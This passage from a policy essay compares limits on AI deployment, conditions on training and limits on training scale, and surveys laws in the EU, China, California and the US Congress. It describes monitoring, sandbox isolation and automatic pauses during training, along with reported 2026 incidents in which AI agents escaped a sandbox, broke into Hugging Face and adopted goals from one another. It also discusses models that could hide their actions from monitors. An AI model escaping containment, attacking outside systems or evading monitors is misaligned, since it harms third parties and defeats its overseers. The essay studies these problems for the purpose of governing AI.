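Most of the plans that Barnett and colleagues assess depend partly on measures that received low grades. For example, Al Ramiah and colleagues want tamper-proof limits on how many operations a chip can contribute to a training run, and licences that a chip needs to keep working. They concede that many of the hardware measures are not ready.

Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety reply, in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, that governments don't have to wait for special chips. The United States and China could each send inspectors into the other's AI companies to read internal messages, code and records of computer use, question employees and examine the data centres. They compare this to the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads by hand.

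Inspectors inside a company could also enforce rules that depend on more than the amount of compute used. For example, they could see whether a company was using reinforcement learning to improve a model's hacking skills or its resistance to misuse, and allow only the second. They could also measure how much more capable the model became, and forbid its release if the gain was too large.

The plan would let each country's main rival read its companies' secrets. Choussat and Khoja argue that these secrets leak anyway, through spies, hackers and employees who change jobs. That may be true, but a government might still refuse to share them openly. Inspectors can also examine only the companies they know about, so the plan still depends on tracking chips to find hidden companies. Choussat and Khoja think this tracking is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips. Their proposal would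 work better for large training runs than for the research that the MIRI agreement would prohibit, since a small group could do some of that research outside any company that the inspectors visit.

### What conditions can a developer set?

A company can adopt conditions on training by itself, without a treaty. These conditions can also be combined with limits. OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes a series of ability thresholds. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. For the first threshold, they would have to show that they can still monitor their models, which has become harder as the models have improved.

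The usual way to show this is a safety case, the kind of argument Google DeepMind would make before a release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that other industries have long used safety cases where a failure could kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to decide whether to develop a system, which includes training it, as well as whether to deploy it.

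Before releasing a model, a developer can test it and argue that it is too weak to help anyone do serious harm. A safety case for training has to support a different claim, because the finished model doesn't exist yet and the run is meant to give it abilities that earlier models lacked. The developer can test earlier versions and forecast what the finished model will be able to do, but it has to rely much more on the safeguards around the run.

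Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" ability in a dangerous area needed safeguards before deployment, and only a model with "Critical" ability also needed them during development. OpenAI went further in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

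The guidelines call for evidence about the model's behaviour, the barriers around it and the monitoring of what it does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures. To improve behaviour, developers should check training tasks for flaws that a model could exploit, and should penalise cheating. The automated graders that score the model's work should not see its written reasoning. If they did, the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well, and people monitoring it could no longer rely on what it wrote.

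To strengthen the barriers, developers should use earlier versions of the model from the same run to attack the sandbox and the systems around it, and so find the gaps before the model does. They should keep tamper-proof records of everything the agents do. If monitoring raises an urgent alert and no one responds in time, the run should pause automatically.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explains who would decide whether a training run goes ahead. Someone other than the safety case's author looks for holes in it and writes a "dissent report" with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and each of them can veto the run. If anyone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw,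 the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

The veto could be valuable because one worried reviewer can stop a run even if everyone else supports it. But everyone who holds the veto works for a company that wants the model. Uber's engineers could also have left the emergency brake on, but they turned it off. OpenAI wants its oversight committee and auditors to be able to examine the safety cases, which could help if they are willing to object. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and no regulator was responsible for enforcing them.

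In November 2026, OpenAI added a simpler rule. The company now believes that developers should train frontier models without live access to the internet (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It trains its own models in sandboxes on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that isolate a program from the physical machine, and it has cut the whole computer cluster off from the internet. To test whether these barriers still hold, OpenAI continually has groups of its strongest models try to escape.

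OpenAI justifies its rule about internet access by saying that alignment is least certain during training. When employees start using the model for practical work, it needs wider access to be useful, so the company must rely more on the model's own behaviour. Such a rule therefore prevents accidents mainly during training, and does little once employees connect the model to their email and code. OpenAI also requires a safety review before the model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

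### How good is the evidence for these conditions?

The best evidence for the new monitoring is a test described in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, in which OpenAI replayed the activity from the July attack with the new system switched on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. Acting on that alert would have given staff plenty of time to prevent the attack.

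But the test was easier than a new incident would be. OpenAI improved its monitoring because of this attack, so its engineers knew what the attack looked like. The replayed agents also couldn't respond to being watched, whereas a capable model that noticed the monitoring might hide what it was doing.

The incident of 20 September was a fairer test, because the engineers didn't know it was coming. The monitoring worked well, and someone began to examine its alert after three minutes. But the network barriers and the automatic shutdown both failed, so staff had to stop the run by hand. OpenAI has since built a control that it says can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control works from the system that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own.

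After an alert, someone still has to order a stop. In June, OpenAI's staff received an alert but advised that the test could continue. Under rules from August, employees must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious violation is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This rule is probably as important as faster detection because it makes stopping the default when people are unsure.

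OpenAI supplied all of this evidence and chose which tests to report. No independent group has replayed the attack, and there is no public record of how often the monitoring misses something. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing failures when it had little commercial reason to. But a regulator deciding whether to rely on these conditions would need someone else to run the tests.

OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but most of the accidents disclosed in 2026 happened while developers were testing models. OpenAI also monitors tests in which its more capable models use tools. But another developer that followed only the guidelines could isolate its training runs and still connect a test to the internet by mistake, as happened with Anthropic's models.

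Conditions also become weaker as models improve. Suppose a model tries to escape in 1,000 runs, succeeds in one of every 100 attempts, and goes unnoticed in one of every ten escapes. The developer can expect one unnoticed escape. If a more capable model tries equally often but succeeds once in ten attempts and goes unnoticed half the time, the developer can expect 50 with the same safeguards. This hypothetical example shows why a developer would have to make the safety case again for each new model, and why OpenAI has its own models attack the barriers. A limit on scale avoids this problem for as long as it holds, because the more capable model isn't trained.

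### The asymmetry between the restrictions

A model that is never trained can't be misused or cause an accident, so a limit on the scale of training covers both risks. A limit on deployment covers mainly misuse, along with the accidents that become likely only when many people use a model. Scher and colleagues mainly fear misalignment, but they argue that people who don't worry about it might still support a halt, because a halt would also prevent the misuse of more powerful AI.

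Conditions on training don't have this advantage. If the engineers had sealed their network perfectly, the flaw-finder would have stayed inside it, but it would have been just as useful to the bank robber once he had an account. Better-behaved models may refuse more of his requests, and stronger security makes the weights harder to steal. Apart from these effects, conditions reduce accidents during training but barely change the risk of misuse.

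| Restriction | The bank robbery | The break-in during a test |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on deployment | Prevented, until the robber finds a similar model elsewhere | Not prevented |
| Conditions on training | Mostly unaffected | Less likely, and easier to stop early |
| Limit on scale | Prevented, if all developers comply | Prevented, if all developers comply |

The last row holds only if the flaw-finder needs more computation than the limit allows. As researchers learn to train models with less computation, a developer will eventually be able to build it within the limit, making both harms possible again. If governments lift the limit suddenly, developers may also make rapid progress using the chips and ideas they have saved up, a problem called overhang.

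The asymmetry also depends on acting early. A limit on scale can prevent both the robbery and the break-in if it takes effect before the flaw-finder exists. Once the company has trained the flaw-finder, a new limit may prevent its successor, but the company still has to decide who may use the existing model, what it can reach and how to keep thieves from copying it.

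## What does each restriction cost?

Limiting deployment takes a model away from honest users as well as criminals and leaves the public less prepared for what AI can do. Limiting the scale of training delays the benefits of future models. It may also let rivals catch up, or lead to a burst of progress when the limit ends. Conditions on training, such as monitoring, seem much less burdensome, although few figures are public.

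### What honest users lose

Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, a problem that Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. For example, a bank's security engineers need to ask the flaw-finding model the same questions a bank robber would. If the model refuses to discuss break-ins, the bank is left with flaws its engineers could have repaired, and criminals who have another way to find those flaws benefit.

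Anderljung and Hazell suggest judging a restriction by two ratios:

value ratio = total harm from misuse ÷ total benefit from use

targetedness ratio = share of the harm prevented ÷ share of the benefit lost

(The paper's wording inverts the second ratio, but its formula matches this version.) If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys.

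In an example with invented numbers, criminals would use the flaw-finder to do $20 million of damage a year, and defenders would use it to prevent $50 million. The value ratio is 20/50, or 0.4. A crude filter prevents 90% of the harm but also removes 60% of the benefit. Vetting customers prevents the same 90% of the harm and removes only 10% of the benefit, because most defenders can prove who they are.

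| Restriction | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Product of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude filter | $18 million | $30 million | 0.6 |
| Vetting | $18 million | $5 million | 3.6 |
| Crude filter, if misuse did ten times the damage | $180 million | $30 million | 6 |

A crude filter does more harm than good unless the stakes are high, and filters can be very crude. When Anderljung and Hazell published their paper in 2023, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 would not generate an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

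Vetting also shuts out some legitimate defenders. A large bank can show that it employs security engineers, but a volunteer who maintains free software may have no employer to vouch for her, even if thousands of companies rely on her code. The defenders who lose access could be those with the fewest other tools.

A restriction can also increase legitimate use by making a service safer or more pleasant. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would get 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in blocking it. Spam filters sometimes block genuine messages, but few people would want email without them.

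### Less money, less learning and less scrutiny

A company that withholds a finished model has already paid to train it and can't earn that money back from customers, including some that would have funded the next model. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), Felipe Calero points out that revenue, investment and research reinforce one another, so a limit on deployment also slows later training. But the effect is indirect, and a regulator can't predict its size. A company with patient investors might keep training anyway, and could even use the chips that would have served customers.

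The company also learns less about how its model behaves with real users, including rare failures that appear only across millions of requests, though it may still learn how to build a stronger model. Zach Stein-Perlman makes this distinction in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), written for the research group AI Impacts. To the extent that companies learn from training rather than deployment, stopping deployment alone lets them keep improving their models. A long deployment limit could therefore make a company better at building powerful models without making it much better at making them safe for the public.

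People outside the company lose a chance to prepare. Schools, employers and legislators form their idea of AI largely from the models they can try, so they will underestimate it if the best models are secret. Stein-Perlman thinks that preparing society mostly requires widespread deployment, though alarming demonstrations could partly substitute for it. Calero likewise thinks people will prepare better for automation if they can see what the models can do, and that governments will be most willing to help workers when job losses are just beginning.

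Academics can't examine a model they can't use, and Anderljung and Hazell worry that society would then understand much less about the limits and effects of powerful AI. This problem is easier to avoid. Stein-Perlman notes that companies could share a model with safety researchers without releasing it to everyone, and those researchers could do most of the work they would do with a public model.

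Restrictions give the people who keep access power over those who lose it. The AI researcher Quintin Pope considers centralised power the biggest threat from AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's survey of a 2023 debate about pausing AI development. Pope argues that AI systems may be more loyal than human subordinates, and that they let people turn money and political power into intelligence more efficiently than before. He would support rules that help small developers catch up with large ones, and he opposes rules that limit AI to a few supposedly safer companies.

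His argument counts heavily against withholding the flaw-finder. The company, and any government agency it chose to help, could break into systems whose owners had no comparable way to find the flaws. Limits on training can concentrate power too, if only a few companies get licences for large runs. A halt that applies to everyone concentrates power less, because no company gets a stronger model to keep for itself.

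### Delayed benefits and rivals who continue

If governments stop developers from training more capable models, they delay any benefits those models would bring. The size of the loss depends on how broad the rule is. Calero objects to a moratorium on new data centres partly because it would hold back specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little risk. The moratorium would also slow the spread of weaker models that people already use. A limit on only the largest training runs would not directly affect either.

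Alexander expects AI regulators to be overcautious, as he thinks American drug regulators are. Most medicines on sale in the United States are safe and work reasonably well, but he says hundreds of thousands of people die because of unnecessary delays in approving new ones. He considers that kind of regulation depressing if the worst AI can do is produce more spam. People who think AI could destroy the world might find it acceptable despite the harm.

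Pausing AI development permanently could also be dangerous. Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. Without AI, he thinks that within 100 years humanity will more likely than not be either dead, most likely from engineered diseases, or well on the way to social collapse. These are one writer's guesses, and he still thinks short, carefully timed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the other dangers.

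A country that pauses alone also gives its rivals time to catch up. Alexander describes an extreme case in which Western companies are about to build a dangerous model and China is two years behind. The West could pause for just under two years, use the time for safety research and still be first. If the gap is six months, as the MIRI researchers estimate, the pause would have to be much shorter. Nobody knows exactly how large the lead is or which model will be the dangerous one, so a government that tried to use its whole lead could easily lose it.

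Among companies, too, those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a weakly enforced pause mainly holds back the developers one would most want in the lead.

### Would a pause backfire?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in the 2023 debate that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely, mainly because researchers improve alignment by trial and error. They see what a model does wrong, change how they train it and check again. A pause at that time would have left them testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose pointed to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose models to study and, in her view, produced theories that were often wrong and led the field into dead ends.

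Belrose also expected a pause to push research into illegal laboratories and countries that had not paused. The laboratories would rent chips abroad, and the least cautious researchers would join companies in those countries, which would invest heavily to get ahead. As those countries caught up, the pausing countries would come under pressure to lift their restrictions quickly, and their developers would then make a sudden leap using better chips released in the meantime. She thought sudden leaps were especially dangerous because researchers would have less time to notice and correct problems.

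The best reply to the objection that a pause would slow alignment research is that researchers could still study existing models. In 2023, they had hardly exhausted what they could learn from GPT-4. Models would also stop becoming more capable during a pause, so alignment research could slow considerably and still narrow the gap with capabilities.

The accidents of 2026 give some support to each side. OpenAI watched models far more capable than GPT-4 and learned that its agents adopted goals from one another. If developers had stopped at GPT-4, nobody would have observed this behaviour, but those agents also wouldn't have broken into Hugging Face.

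David Manheim replied that few people wanted the kind of pause Belrose was attacking, a temporary one that ended with developers free to train whatever they liked. He wanted governments to use the time to set up a regulator, somewhat like the one for medicines, that would quickly approve small models and closely examine the most powerful ones. If the regulator stays in place afterwards, companies cannot all leap ahead when the pause ends. This largely answers the worry about sudden progress, though it relies on governments keeping the regulator when rivals are catching up.

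The debaters also disagreed about whether countries would cooperate. Manheim cited arms treaties and the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A commenter, Gerald Monroe, answered that many countries had built nuclear weapons anyway. Manheim concluded that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued, but he didn't accept that it was practically impossible.

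Underlying this debate was a disagreement about how well alignment was going. Belrose took developers' success in making chatbots behave as a good sign. Steven Byrnes and others replied that a model might learn to say agreeable things to the people in charge of it while having different aims. The break-ins of 2026 show that a model can be polite in conversation and still attack strangers' computers when it has tools and a difficult task. That makes good behaviour in a chatbot weaker evidence than Belrose took it to be, though the break-ins don't settle whether models hide their aims.

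Manheim concluded that most of the disagreement in the debate was about predictions rather than values. If alignment is going well, a pause would achieve little, and even moderate side effects are a good reason to reject it. Someone who thinks alignment is going badly can accept every side effect Belrose raised and still want the pause.

### How much progress returns when a pause ends?

The sudden leap Belrose describes is an example of overhang. During a pause on large training runs, manufacturers keep improving their chips and researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Developers can't use these improvements in a large run until the pause ends, and then they can use all of them at once.

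Suppose that usable training power, the combined effect of developers' money, chips and methods, grows tenfold a year. It then grows by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times, in six months. If a government bans runs larger than today's for six months and this growth continues during the ban, developers can start a run about three times larger as soon as the ban ends.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 times today's training power, which developers would reach in 24 months without a pause. The table shows how a six-month pause starting today changes that timeline, depending on how much usable training power grows during the pause.

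| Growth during the pause | First run after the pause | Dangerous model arrives | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues in full | 3.2 times today's | Month 24 | None |
| Continues at half the rate | 1.8 times today's | Month 27 | 3 months |
| Stops | Same as today's | Month 30 | 6 months |

If growth continues in full during a pause, overhang cancels the whole delay. The pause would then help only if the dangerous model was due before the pause ended. For example, with a six-month pause, a model due in month four would arrive two months later, in month six.

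Calero argues that the length of the "critical window" matters most. This is the period when models are close enough to being dangerous that preparation is most useful. Suppose the window in the example runs from 10 to 100 times today's training power. With no pause, it lasts from month 12 to month 24. If the pause ends in month six and developers take a year to use up the overhang, they enter the window in month 14 and still reach the dangerous level in month 24. The pause shortens the window from 12 months to ten and adds two months before it, when researchers know less about what they are preparing for.

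A slowdown inside the window has the opposite effect, giving everyone more time to prepare. If governments let training power grow only 3.2-fold a year from month 12, developers take two years instead of one to get from 10 to 100 times today's level. But by the end of those two years, they could have reached 1,000 times today's level without the limit, so the overhang is tenfold. Calero warns that a growing overhang makes a limit harder to enforce, partly because a company that breaks the rules gains a bigger advantage.

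He would therefore usually choose a limit that a regulator can tighten or relax, rather than a short, complete pause. He accepts that a full pause could be right if danger appears abruptly, or if preparation takes so long that slower growth wouldn't provide enough time. He also accepts that the extra time helps little if nobody uses it to prepare.

All of this depends on how much progress returns after a pause. AI Impacts looked at several hundred graphs of other technologies for *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) and found no good example of overhang. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but they didn't quite get back to the old trend before progress paused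 again.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons for the lack of examples of overhang. Governments often extend temporary bans, or replace them with permanent rules. Investors leave a field that has been banned once, and students choose other careers. AI companies also buy so many of the most advanced chips that a pause in AI would slow improvements in chips. The lack of examples is fairly weak evidence that overhang wouldn't happen, though, because few governments have ever banned progress in a technology and then completely lifted the ban.

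*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a forum post, adds that developers need not only chips but also trained staff, better tools and large engineering projects, some of which can't start until others have finished. It argues that safety researchers would lose much time only if developers used up an overhang within months, which it considers unlikely. Stein-Perlman similarly argues that a developer will do better with a very large training run if it has already done one a tenth of the size. He thinks developers would partly catch up, but doesn't claim to know how much.

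These objections are strongest against the idea of full catch-up after a long, broad pause. A six-month pause on only the largest runs would probably deter few investors or students. Calero assumes that chips and methods would keep improving at their usual pace during such a pause, but says a chip shortage could limit the overhang.

Stein-Perlman's analysis suggests that two common objections to a pause, that it would create overhang and that it would waste the leader's advantage, trade off against each other and cannot both apply in full. If progress catches up completely, a company that paused for six months soon returns to where it would have been, and its rivals overtake it only briefly, if at all. If progress merely resumes at the old speed, there is no sudden leap, but the company loses six months to any rival that continued. If progress catches up partially, the pause causes some of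 both problems.

The effects of a pause also depend on whether governments ever lift it. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, warned that a pause might last much longer than its supporters intended, as some nuclear and genetic moratoria have. If he is right, developers may never use the overhang, but everyone waits longer for the benefits of AI, and the limit becomes harder to enforce every year.

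### More time to misuse existing models

In 2023, Stein-Perlman also pointed out that slower progress leaves more time for people to misuse AI before more powerful AI can help to stop them. If a government pauses training because it fears accidents, the robber may have longer to use the current flaw-finder against banks before they get better defences. Calero adds that the longer developers hold models just short of the dangerous level, the more time thieves have to steal the weights and other developers have to build something similar.

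The size of this effect depends on how the next model would have changed the rate of misuse. In the earlier invented example, public access to the flaw-finder led to 0.1 serious misuses a year, and public access to a more capable model led to one a year. Delaying the more capable model by six months means 0.05 expected misuses with the old model instead of 0.5 with the new one, so the pause reduces misuse. It would increase misuse only if the next model helped defenders so much that the rate fell below 0.1 a year.

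That could happen in computer security, as Mozilla's early fixes to Firefox suggest, but it seems less likely in biology, where defences take longer to build. In either field, a government that pauses training has good reason to keep limiting who can use existing models, since people will use them for longer. It should also worry about open-weight developers, whose models were only four to seven months behind those of the leading companies in hacking in mid-2026. If the pause covers only the leading companies, others could publish similar models before it ends.

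### What have people measured?

To assess a filter against misuse, we would want to know how often it blocks honest people and how often it blocks criminals. Anderljung and Hazell give comparable rates for a related tool, OpenAI's early detector of AI-written text, which correctly recognised 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If a filter on the flaw-finder were equally accurate, and a refusal deprived honest and criminal users of the same share of what they wanted, the targetedness ratio would be about 2.9. With the value ratio of 0.4 from the first example, the product would be just under 1.2, so the filter would barely be worth having. It would also let through about three-quarters of the misuse.

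How much a limit on training burdens AI companies depends on which computation it covers. Calero cites an estimate that the final training run uses only about 10% of the computation in a company's research and development. A rule that caps only final runs would leave the other 90% or so unrestricted. This would burden companies little, but it would also let them keep developing better methods, which adds to the overhang. The estimate comes from one company in one year, with some support from the accounts of smaller Chinese companies.

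For conditions on training, the most useful number is OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds an average of 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors, as Help Net Security reports. A developer that couldn't get more chips would need a little over seven months to do six months of fully monitored work, a much shorter delay than stopping for six months. OpenAI produced the estimate itself, and the added computation varies by type of work.

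Computation is only part of the expense. OpenAI said that making its research systems more secure had taken a lot of engineering work and caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research, but the report gives no figure for either. In August 2026, many of its training runs and tests were still waiting for secure systems. OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment work to these systems first, so the delays probably fell more heavily on research that makes models more capable. That answers part of Belrose's objection, because a developer can slow its most dangerous work while its safety researchers keep studying its best models.

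## Which stage do laws regulate?

Most AI laws impose their main duties when a company offers a model to the public, so they address misuse better than accidents during training and testing. California's law is the clearest exception. Its duties begin with training and also cover the company's own use of a model, though they mostly require the company to publish a safety plan and follow it. None of the Californian, European or Chinese rules require a developer to get permission before training.

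A legal duty can concern one stage but apply only if a company does something at a later stage. Suppose a law requires only companies that sell a flaw-finding model to have tested it on a sealed network. A company that kept the model for itself would have no such duty, even if its engineers ran the same test and the model got out. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) advise lawmakers to identify the harm precisely and target whoever is best placed to prevent it. In this example, the developer is best placed to prevent the break-in, but the law would not cover a developer with no customers.

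### Europe's duties begin with the market

The European Union's AI Act (2024) puts its duties for general-purpose models on "providers", companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and place it on the market. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU, whether for payment or for free.

Providers of the most capable models have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can add other models. According to the Commission's guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land (2025), the provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

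A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. This duty is the closest the Act comes to regulating training itself, because it can arise before training begins, but the developer can start without waiting for an answer. A developer that never intends to supply the model in Europe can also argue that it isn't a provider.

For a model that does go on the European market, the duties also cover earlier stages. The guidelines treat the main pretraining run as the start of the model's life, and the Act requires providers to assess risks from development as well as from use. A code of practice sets out how to do this. The code is voluntary, as the law firm BCLP notes, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess risks throughout a model's life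 and to protect the model from theft. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, points out that the chapter counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A company may use that ability mainly internally.

### The dispute over internal use in Europe

Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. He considers it an open question whether the Act covers a model during such a period, or one that the company never releases.

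The argument for coverage begins with the difference between a model and a system, which is a product built around a model, such as a programming assistant. The Act applies to a provider that puts a system into service in the EU, which it defines to include supplying the system for the provider's own use. So it seems to cover an assistant that a company builds for its own engineers in Paris. Pistillo also discusses a clause on systems whose output people use in the EU, which might extend the Act to a laboratory in California.

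Even if this argument succeeds, it may have little effect. The Act's heavier duties for systems apply mainly to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, which probably don't include writing code or running experiments. The systemic-risk duties would matter more for accidents, but they apply to models on the market.

The preamble to the Act exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This wording could also imply that the duties apply when a company uses a secret model to build a successor that it will sell, since the secret model is arguably essential to a product. But a preamble guides interpretation and can't create a duty by itself.

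The argument against coverage relies on two exclusions. The first exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. An AI company could argue that a model that runs its experiments qualifies, although "solely" is hard to defend if the experiments lead to a commercial product.

The second exclusion is for research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads this as covering all activity before internal or external deployment, so that pretraining and later training both fall outside the Act. Another summary, in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, concludes only that such activities do not trigger the Act by themselves, which leaves room for duties concerning a model's training to apply once it is on the market.

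If the flaw-finder escaped during a test before anyone had put it to use, the second exclusion would probably apply. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but a company that meant to keep the model on a closed network could argue that it never began such a test. If employees had already been using the model for weeks, whether the exclusion applied would depend on how the dispute about internal use is resolved. The same problem arises with the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI did not intend to release it.

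### China regulates services to the public

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

The measures do regulate training. Providers must use lawful data sources, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal information where the law requires it. Those whose services can influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. But these duties, too, fall on companies that offer a service to the public. The measures would not cover a company that trained the flaw-finder and tested it in private, though other Chinese laws, including those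 against hacking, would still apply.

The measures target misuse, along with political and other content that the government prohibits. They do little about accidents before release, and they don't give inspectors the power to examine a Chinese company's training runs, which the inspection plans in the earlier section on training would require.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. As enacted in 2025, the law treats a company as a "frontier developer" once it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, even if no customer has used the model. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

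A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The plan must cover "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of the developer's models (quoted in Pistillo), including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of its assessments of internal use, and publish a separate report when it releases a new model.

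SB 53 covers both misuse and accidents, including some that happen before release. Its weakness is that the developer largely decides which precautions are good enough. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published plan, but the law sets no standard for how strictly to isolate a test network.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It includes loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The attack on Hugging Face met neither condition. It might have counted as a case of a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but that is reportable only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer could easily argue that a break-in like this one didn't qualify.

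New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original bill, passed in 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law closely follows California's SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety plan that covers internal use, and they have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. The amendment therefore removed a limit on deployment and kept less demanding duties that begin before release.

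Illinois' SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit of developers' compliance, starting in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new American rules. The audit is required whether or not the company has released anything, so it could catch a developer neglecting its duties while a model is still secret. But it only checks compliance, so its value depends on how much the underlying duties require.

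### The bill that would have applied before training

In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut everything down, including the training.

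A second group of duties would have applied before the developer offered the model to others or used it, even internally, for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation. The developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and would have been barred from using or releasing it if the risk was unreasonable.

The duties before training would have mattered most for the break-in. A working shutdown could have shortened the incident of 20 September 2026, when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed, though it would not have kept the model inside its network. The bill would also have limited release, so it addressed the bank robbery too.

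Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their cost and size, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it would have imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model, possibly at the expense of innovation. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he signed SB 53 a year later.

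Newsom's argument about settings makes sense for many accidents after release, when a model's permissions matter as much as its abilities, but it is less convincing for accidents during training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test that OpenAI believed was isolated, and a list of high-risk settings probably would not have included it. His objection to regulating by size is better founded, because as training becomes more efficient, more capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold.

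### What Congress is considering

No federal law yet imposes comparable duties. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

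The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would make such reviews compulsory. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a model before its first release. It would look for abilities that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill targets misuse, and the review would come too late to prevent an accident during the company's own tests.

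The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack began inside a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied to it.

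*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a licence before release. Another, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would set up a regulator that could block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would apply at an earlier stage. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal deployment and release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could limit how fast a company's models improve or how much it puts into developing them. It could also require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended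 actions their models took against outsiders, as happened in the break-in.

Those powers would make the SAFE AI Act the only one of the three that could limit the pace of training. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt development or deployment would start almost immediately. During those 18 months, the government could react to a dangerous model more easily than it could set conditions in advance.

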